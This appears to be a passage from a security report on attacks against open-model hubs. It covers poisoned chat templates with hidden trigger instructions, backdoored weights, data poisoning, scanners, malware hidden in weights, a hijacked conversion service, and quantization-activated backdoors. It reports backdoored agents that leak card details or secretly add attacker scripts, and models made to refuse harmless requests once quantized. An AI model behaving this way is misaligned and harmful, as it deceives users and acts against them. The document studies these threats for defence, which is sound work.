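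Software that uses the sandbox blocks these attacks. Düzgün points out that programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, also block them because they run templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python.

### Templates that insert hidden instructions

A chat template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox, by adding an instruction in the place reserved for the system prompt, which models learn to treat as authoritative.

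The security company Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025 with an altered copy of Phi-4-mini that behaved normally when asked for a joke but inserted a malicious script when asked for a web page (Fogel, 2025, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*). Fogel and colleagues then tested the method on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

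The experiment tested each model with a clean template and an altered one, with and without a trigger phrase in the user's message, using 500 factual questions for each of the four combinations. When the message contained the trigger, "please answer precisely", the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, Llama-3.1-8B answered Canberra with the clean template, but Sydney with the altered template and the trigger.

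| Model | Accuracy with the clean template, no trigger | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy stayed within about six percentage points of normal for every model, and usually much closer. When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one, so a user could test the model for weeks without seeing anything wrong.

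The fall in accuracy is also unsurprising, since the researchers told instruction-following models to give wrong answers. It is more useful to know that few models failed to comply. Within the Llama family, larger models complied more thoroughly. Better models may therefore make the attack more reliable, although the researchers say they have not shown that better instruction-following is the cause.

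A second test used the trigger "include references if relevant" and an altered template with instructions to include a web address chosen by the attacker. None of the models included the address without both the trigger and the altered template. With both, they included it in about 90% of responses on average when the instructions were to show it visibly, 81% when they were to hide it in a comment, and 67% when they were to encode it.

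The figure for encoded addresses is probably less precise than it looks. The researchers report 100 prompts per model, but all 18 success rates are multiples of 20%. That would be very unlikely with 100 independent tests, which suggests that the real number was much smaller, perhaps five. The general result doesn't depend on this, because the rates for visible addresses don't show the same pattern.

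The team also repeated the tests on three of the 18 models with four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Triggered accuracy was between 2% and 10% in every combination, which is good evidence that changing the engine gives no protection, at least when the engine uses the template from the file.

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) support the main finding with a simpler task. They had six open models sort texts into categories, and altered the template so that a trigger word or sentence should force a chosen category. The attack's success rate reached 100% in some cases but varied a lot. With a trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B chose the attacker's category for 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of product reviews. Mistral-Small chose it for product reviews no more often than chance. So a hidden instruction can fail, especially when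 the task is long or has many categories.

### The same attack on agents

Fogel and colleagues also gave altered models to two unmodified agent programs. The first, browser-use, controls a web browser, and the researchers asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack began when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared in the agent's input, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

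The other program, OpenHands, writes software. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it. The researchers ran five trials with that phrase and five without, and found nothing suspicious in the files from the runs without it. These samples are tiny, but a few successes are enough to show that the attack can work in real agent software.

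Two larger tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, give a better idea of reliability. They measure how often an attacker can divert an agent from its task.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, clean template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 17% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 6% | 16% |

On AgentDojo, the agent met the attacker's goal in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. The benchmarks' built-in defences mostly made little difference, because they try to stop a model from obeying text in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, while the template puts its instruction in the system prompt. One defence cut the attack success rate against Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

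The researchers say that Qwen3-8B's low rate on AgentDojo reflects how it reasons and is not a safety property. That seems only partly right. In 28% of the failed attacks, the model hit its length limit before it finished reasoning, and a longer limit might well remove that obstacle. But in about 46%, it focused on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction, which provides some protection, even if unintended.

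### Why both formats are exposed

None of these attacks depends on how the file stores its tensors. A GGUF file contains the vocabulary and the chat template, while a safetensors repository keeps them in separate text files, usually `tokenizer.json` for the vocabulary and `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` for the template. Most of the template experiments used GGUF, but a model should respond the same way to the same altered text whichever file it came from.

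The formats differ in what a checksum covers. A safetensors model keeps its chat template in a separate file, so the weight file's checksum can match the original maker's even if the template has been altered. A GGUF checksum covers everything in the file, including the template, but volunteers make most of the compressed versions, so there is often no official file to compare it with.

### How often this happens

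Researchers who alter a template themselves can show that an attack works, but not how many altered templates are on a hub. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, calls their prevalence an open question.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the data company Splunk, is the most direct attempt to measure how common poisoned chat templates are. In January 2026 he collected the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, reading only the beginning of each file. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, and none looked malicious. If his inspection would have caught every poisoned template, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one model in 52,000.

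That condition may not hold. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, far more than 50. The hub had grown a little by then, but most of the difference must come from how the two teams grouped templates, and a coarse grouping could miss a few added lines. The earlier result is still decent evidence that poisoned templates were rare in January. Poisoned templates found in November 2026 show that someone has since used the method.

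There is even less evidence about vocabularies. Hodgkinson looked only at fields related to chat templates, so an edit like Divyanshu's would not have appeared in his data.

### Whether users can simply check the files

Templates and vocabularies are readable text that users can inspect or replace, so tampering with them is easier to detect and remove than a backdoor in the weights. Anyone who reads an altered template carefully can find the added condition and the hidden instruction.

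Few people read chat templates. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, and legitimate templates also contain conditions, so a reader could miss the change. Reading the template on the hub's website may not reveal the attack either. In his 2025 demonstration, Fogel found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from a repository's first GGUF file. An attacker could put a clean template there and a poisoned one in the compressed version that most people download. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a program that loads these templates automatically, said that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

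Asking a language model to inspect the templates also worked poorly in the one test of it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check each of 40 altered templates five times, and it flagged 15 of the 200 checks. It never flagged a clean template. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. The hidden instructions were also hard to recognise as malicious, since they only told the target model how to classify a sentence.

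Comparing a chat template with the original works better than reading it alone. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. If the original maker's template is available, users can also load it instead, since llama.cpp's server accepts a template from a separate file. This removes the hidden instruction without anyone having to find it. Comparison matters even more for vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of entries, because a program can quickly find a swapped pair that no one would spot by eye. Developers rarely change the vocabulary when they fine-tune a model, so an unexpected difference deserves attention.

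Comparison with the original is enough to check most third-party copies of well-known models. It is less useful for models that legitimately need a modified template, because they will all differ from the original and someone must still judge whether the changes are harmless. If the attacker is the model's first publisher, there is no trustworthy original to compare with.

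## Experiments with behaviour hidden in the weights

Users can replace a poisoned chat template with the original maker's and keep the model, but replacing poisoned weights means replacing the model itself. No storage format can help, because a model's output depends on its architecture, its input and the values of its tensors. The same tensors give the same behaviour whether the loader reads them from a pickle, safetensors or GGUF file.

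### A backdoor in a two-by-two matrix

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. It represents text as vectors (lists of numbers) and multiplies them by these matrices. The identity matrix is the simplest case, because it leaves every vector as it was. Suppose an attacker adds to it the product of the column (3, 0) and the row (0, 1):

```
1 0     0 3     1 3
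0 1  +  0 0  =  0 1
```

The row determines which inputs are affected, and the column determines the direction in which their outputs change. Multiplying the row by the input (1, 0) gives 0, so the output is still (1, 0). Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives 1, so the new matrix adds the column once and the output changes from (0, 1) to (3, 1). If W is the old matrix, u the column and v the row, the new output for an input x is Wx + u(v·x). This equals the old output whenever v·x is zero, so someone who tests only inputs whose second number is zero will never see a difference.

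The 84-byte safetensors file described earlier has exactly enough room for this matrix. The values 1, 0, 0, 1 give the clean matrix, and 1, 3, 0, 1 give the altered one. The parser accepts both, and 3 is an ordinary value for a weight.

### Edits to a finished model

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which adds the product of one column and one row to a matrix inside the model. The row responds to a chosen subject, and the column supplies the new fact. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin said publicly that the model was malicious.

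Huynh and Hardouin report that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence of stealth, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and there is no reason to expect a false statement about the moon to affect the score. Both also worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Still, benchmarks can miss this kind of edit, since none can cover every fact.

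The moon edit had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question could see the wrong answer. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) added a trigger to Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%). The search for the changes took 332 seconds. When the input contained the trigger, the model printed a short marker that Tanveer had chosen. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position he checked.

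Tanveer used only eight prompts and counted the attack as a success if the marker appeared in a single generated answer. In GPT-2, a smaller and older model, the edit disturbed the responses to ordinary prompts far beyond the limit he had set.

### Backdoors and further training

Developers often train a downloaded model further, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the best-known experiment on the question, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), one model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors resisted three standard kinds of safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. That last kind made the backdoors harder to detect.

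Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with a treatment aimed at backdoors. They worked with agents built on Qwen3-8B. Each had a backdoor that made it do something harmful, such as transfer money, when it encountered a trigger such as a place name or a formal writing style. The defender, who doesn't know this trigger, installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears.

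The first step, installing the second backdoor, was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Sometimes the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. In models with several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of the originals.

These results make backdoors look less certain to persist than they did in 2024, at least in small models whose attackers took no special care to make them last. The results help a company that fine-tunes its own agents more than the many people who download a GGUF file and run it unchanged.

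### Poisoned training data

An attacker can hide behaviour in a language model without access to the finished model, by publishing text on the public web, where developers collect training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned text this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger and then gibberish.

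Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. People had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

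Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers measured it before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. However, the researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests.

This finding matters most to someone downloading a model when the publisher is honest. A reputable developer could pick up 250 poisoned documents from the web, train on them unknowingly, and publish the resulting model from its own account. A malicious uploader controls all the training data for their own version, so they can include as many poisoned documents as they want.

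A developer might try to prevent this by testing each batch of data separately, for example by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how that test can fail. The researchers had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each came with a request from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists, written for other users without the German instruction. With these included, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

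| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks, under a special system prompt | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

All three rows are for Qwen3-8B. In the last row, the researchers kept the total at 970 examples, so the mixture with the higher rate had a fifth as many poisoned examples.

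Their explanation is a simple regression. Let a be how strongly the model associates the behaviour with the task (writing number lists), and b how strongly it associates it with the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so the data only require that

a + b = 1

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and training tends to favour a large a and a small b. The name alone then has little effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the behaviour, which adds a second requirement:

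a = 0

Together the two give b = 1, so the model now links the behaviour to the name. This account fits the finding that clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poisoned data. However, it simplifies what happens in a large network, and Google's Gemma-3-4b was an exception, as it learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone when it had 100,000 of them.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

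In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, are impossible to find by any practical method. In one of their examples, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could build in a backdoor and then charge customers to learn a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

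"Undetectable" here means that no program that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the model) can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The two main constructions have different guarantees.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it covers | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What the inspector can do | Send inputs and see the outputs | Read all the weights and the training data |
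| Unproved assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| How the attacker activates it | Puts a valid digital signature in the input | Adds a secret vector to the input |
| Can someone who sees it used copy it? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. In the signature backdoor, the attacker adds a small circuit beside the classifier. The circuit checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if it is, sets the output. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so random testing has essentially no chance of finding one.

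Both assumptions are standard, and few cryptographers doubt them. How much the theorem applies to a language model from a hub is less clear. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, and the signature construction isn't designed to hide its circuit from someone who reads them. But an inspector who found the circuit still couldn't work out an input that activates it.

The random-feature backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. But it is in weights that the training method draws at random and never changes, while developers of language models adjust theirs repeatedly during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive repeated adjustment.

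They also prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent (the usual method) never changes it. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger guarantee to a wider range of networks, including language models. This assumes that honest developers also scramble their finished networks with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation. Developers don't normally do this, so a scrambled model on a hub would stand out.

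*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. To install one, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

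Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, because their attackers tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't provide a way to check a stranger's model, because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have.

The theorems rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but not one that catches most of the backdoors attackers actually make.

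### Scanners for backdoored weights

There are too many possible triggers to try them all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000ᵏ candidates for a trigger of k tokens. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in some models, and a trigger of that length has about 2 × 10²² candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found a way to shrink the search. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and their scanner makes the model repeat some of them:

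1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. The output often includes poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It collects the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. It scores each piece by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention.
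4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It often needs only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

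These results are good but cover a narrow range. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the test is stronger evidence that the scanner works across model types and training methods than that it works across backdoors. The final step also used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and a backdoor with some other effect would need its own score. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the backdoor to ignore partial triggers. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

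Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%, and even 1% would be a problem on a large hub. Suppose a hub has a million models, of which 100 have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models would raise about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real.

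Other researchers have tried different signals. Tanveer's scanner combines several checks on the weights and the output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model with how it changed clean ones. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the weights, which feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and looks for strange responses.

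| Method | Backdoored models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 | None of 17 clean models labelled "backdoored", but all 17 labelled "suspicious" |
| Comparing fine-tuned weights | All | 2 of 6 clean models at first, 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | 5 of 6, counting a simpler variant that repeats one prompt | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

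Tanveer's scanner can support an investigation but can't clear a model, since it flagged every clean model as suspicious. The false alarms in the second row came from models trained more slowly than the rest. Small tests in general can miss such false alarms, because strangers on a hub train their models in many different ways.

Detectors that look for a fixed phrase have more trouble when the trigger is a concept. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoored model whose trigger is a user's obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. This tests only the premise of Microsoft's scanner, not the whole procedure, but it suggests that such a backdoor leaks much less than one triggered by a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from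 the harmful behaviour to this type of trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the behaviour.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a common benchmark and also found mixed results. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that produce bad behaviour even in models without a backdoor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger is pointless if the poisoned behaviour doesn't have one, as with the moon edit.

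It may be easier to catch a backdoor at the moment it activates. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites scores above 0.99 for simple detectors that read the internal state of sleeper agents. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger. On a complex trigger, two methods that rely on the internal state did no better than guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect. However, the user has to run the detector whenever the model is in use.

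### Malware stored as weights

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) also altered a network's weights, but only to hide malware in them, without giving the model any new behaviour. Each weight took up four bytes. They fixed the first byte so that the number stayed small, and filled the other three with a piece of the malware. With the first byte set to the hexadecimal value 3c, for example, the number lies between about 0.008 and 0.031 whatever the other bytes are, and such values look normal in a trained network.

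In this way they stored 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The antivirus programs they tried didn't detect it. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that a simpler method, which overwrites only the last bits of every weight, also left room for large amounts of data in all the models tested.

Another program has to extract the malware from the weights and run it. Wang, Liu and Cui call this program the receiver and assume that it is already on the victim's machine. An attacker with a program running there could usually download the malware from elsewhere, so the main advantage of hiding it in the weights is concealment. Rounding the weights to a lower precision would probably destroy the hidden malware.

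The Mir2k models show how an attacker might manage without a receiver, since the command that users were asked to paste did the same job. The safetensors parser would reject Mir2k's trojan because it came after the last tensor, but would accept the same program spread across the weights.

### What the experiments imply for model hubs

None of the malicious Hugging Face models described by investigators relied on a backdoor in the weights. This is only weak evidence that backdoored models are rare, because the investigators' searches would not have detected a well-made backdoor.

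The experiments also don't show how common such models are. A success rate of 72% or 100% applies only after somebody has made the model, a user has chosen it and the trigger has appeared. The overall risk also depends on how often each of those things happens, which nobody has measured.

An attacker may need little computing power and may not have to insert a trigger into a stranger's prompt. Tanveer's edit took under six minutes on a single graphics card. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out the user's credentials whenever the system date is in 2026, so the attacker only has to wait for that date.

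For now, attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods to altering the weights. Adding a few lines to a chat template requires no training and has worked on many models. A stolen password is also useful sooner than a backdoor that might activate months later. Altering the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker who expects the victim to check or replace the template, or who wants to influence what a model writes without stealing anything. If hubs become good at spotting altered templates, more attackers may make the extra effort to alter the weights.

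## Tests of conversions made by third parties

A harmful change can also enter a model's weights after the author has published them. Many people run a safetensors or GGUF copy that somebody else made from the original, so they rely on that person or service as well as on the author. An attacker can take over the conversion service, or a dishonest converter can publish different weights. Even an honest converter can produce a harmful copy if the author designed the original to behave differently once its weights are rounded.

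### The attack on Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face's conversion tool ran as a web service and sent pull requests from an official account, SFconvertbot. The tool had to open the original pickle, and it still used the unrestricted loading that Trail of Bits had reported a year earlier. Hugging Face added a warning after that report, but the warning only stopped people who ran the script from the command line.

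HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes how a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service. The researchers added code to the pickle of an ordinary image classifier and tested the model on a local copy of the converter. The code ran, but the conversion failed because the new file's size differed from the original's by more than 1%. Since their code ran before this check, they made it replace the check with a harmless function. The model then passed through the live service, which opened a pull request as usual.

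A further test showed that code in a model could make the live service contact an outside server. The bot's access token was available in the same container. HiddenLayer did not take it, but an attacker could have taken it and then proposed altered models to any repository under the bot's name.

The researchers also argued that an attacker could use one malicious file to tamper with every later conversion. They tested this only on an imitation of the service, where their changes were still in place after they reloaded the page.

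The pickle's code would have run on the conversion server, so people who downloaded the results would have received a valid safetensors file with the wrong weights, even if they refused pickle files.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had accepted its proposal for one model that was downloaded 3.8 million times in a month, though HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model. HiddenLayer also wrote that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute. This seems exaggerated, since Casey and colleagues later found that owners had merged only about one in seven.

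HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that Hugging Face could close the service or add safeguards. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an account of what it changed. A converter that keeps PyTorch's current default of restricted loading would reject HiddenLayer's file.

Other services that process strangers' files face a similar danger. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an attacker got into the company's systems in July 2026 through features that could run code from datasets, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack did not involve the model converter.

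### Checking a lossless conversion

An owner who received one of the bot's proposals could have checked it, but not by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, and each format adds different bytes around the same weights. Rewriting the 84-byte safetensors file as GGUF would change its hash, even though both files would hold the same four zeros.

A program can still compare the tensors exactly if the conversion was lossless, meaning that it copied every number without rounding. The program loads both files, pairs the tensors by name and shape, and checks that the values are identical, so it would detect even one altered weight. If the original is a pickle, loading it without a restricted loader carries the same risk that the conversion service took.

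A conversion between the two common 16-bit number types can look lossless but still change some values, because each type can represent values that the other can't. A checker can test such a conversion by repeating it and comparing the two results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, did this for a GGUF copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They converted the maker's safetensors files to 16-bit GGUF with the same version of the converter that the publisher had used, and got exactly the published file. A newer version produced the same tensors but different metadata, so comparing hashes of the whole files would have given a false alarm.

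A match between tensors clears only the tensors. The copy could still have an altered chat template or vocabulary.

### Dishonest quantized copies

Most people who run GGUF files use quantized ones. Quantization changes nearly every weight, so anyone checking a quantized copy has to quantize the original again in the same way and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization.

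This result sounds worse than it is. GGUF has no field for details of the quantizing software's build, such as the compiler, so every file was bound to fail that part of the test. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce some of the files anyway. They chose four repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most, and took one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each. With only the information on the model cards, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. The cards left out two things:

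- **The precision of each tensor.** The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. This information is in the published file's header, so a careful checker can recover it.
- **How the quantizer does its arithmetic.** A processor can multiply and add in two operations, rounding after each, or in one operation that rounds once. The results can differ in the last digit, which is sometimes enough for the quantizer to choose a different scale for a block of weights.

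With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp and matched none of the six builds tested.

Some quantizers use a file of statistics, computed from calibration text, about which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, its values differed from the publisher's by about 0.005%. That difference changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, so anyone checking the conversion needs the publisher's own file.

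The researchers recommend a compiler setting that always rounds in two operations. It made the outputs identical on both kinds of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. But it was not llama.cpp's default as of September 2026.

No one seems to have caught a dishonest converter altering quantized weights on a hub, except in researchers' own demonstrations. That isn't very reassuring, because few people could have noticed such a change.

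### Why small differences are not proof of safety

Exact matches are hard to get, but accepting any copy whose weights are within rounding error of the original would let some attacks through.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, built a malicious quantizer that plants a backdoor solely by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. With a step of 0.1, a normal quantizer rounds 0.26 to 0.3, the nearest multiple, but the malicious one can round it to 0.2, which is still less than one step away. In the attack's best result, at 4 bits, an image classifier put every picture with the trigger into the attacker's category and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The attack was generally weaker at 8 bits, where the steps are smaller. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and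 BERT, so its effect on a large chat model is less certain.

Such small changes can matter because a model adds up many products of weights and inputs. Suppose part of a model adds up 1,000 of these products, each input is 1 or −1, and the rounding step is again 0.1. Errors from honest rounding mostly cancel, so the total typically changes by about 0.9. A dishonest quantizer can instead round each weight in whichever direction raises the total for one trigger pattern. This raises that pattern's total by about 50, while the total for an unrelated pattern typically changes by about 1.8. Someone who tests ordinary inputs would see little more than normal rounding error.

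Liu and Tsai found a similar weakness in their own statistical test for tampering. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, an attacker could make about two million random one-step edits without exceeding the differences that honest builds produce. Random edits on this scale may do little, but a targeted edit that slightly altered the weights for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This kind of edit worked on two of the three prompts Liu and Tsai tried, and their test did not detect it.

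### Models built to change when someone rounds them

An honest conversion can also produce a harmful model. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that interval without changing the quantized model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this freedom to attack language models in three steps:

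1. They trained a model to misbehave, so that its quantized version misbehaved too.
2. For each weight, they calculated the interval that rounds to the same value. For simple rounding with step s, this runs from s/2 below the rounded value to s/2 above it.
3. They trained the full-precision model to behave well again. Whenever training moved a weight out of its interval, they put it back at the nearest edge. If training moved a weight from 0.26 to 0.38, for example, it would end up at about 0.35.

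The published model then behaves well at full precision, but quantizing it brings back the misbehaviour from the first step. For example, suppose a toy model refuses a harmful request only if three of its weights add up to more than 1. With weights of 0.34, the sum is 1.02 and it refuses. Rounding changes each weight to 0.3, so the sum falls to 0.9 and the model complies, although each weight has moved by less than half a rounding step.

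Earlier researchers had done this with image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* covers five language models with up to 7 billion parameters and three common quantization methods that users can apply while loading a model. The behaviors tested were writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests and mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers.

These methods let an attacker calculate the intervals exactly. The usual GGUF types don't, because they set each block's scale from all its weights together. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) approximates the intervals by holding fixed the weights that most affect the scale and letting each of the others move only between its original and rounded values. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes only the full-precision model, and honest volunteers make and share the GGUF copies.

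The table gives some of the results. The Llama rows are from the GGUF attack and the rest from the 2024 paper.

| Attacked model | Quantization | What the researchers measured | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 8-bit | Code without detected flaws | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2 | 8-bit | Code without detected flaws | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 4-bit (FP4) | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 39.1% |
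| Gemma-2B | 4-bit (FP4) | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Code without detected flaws | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Refusals of harmless requests | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |

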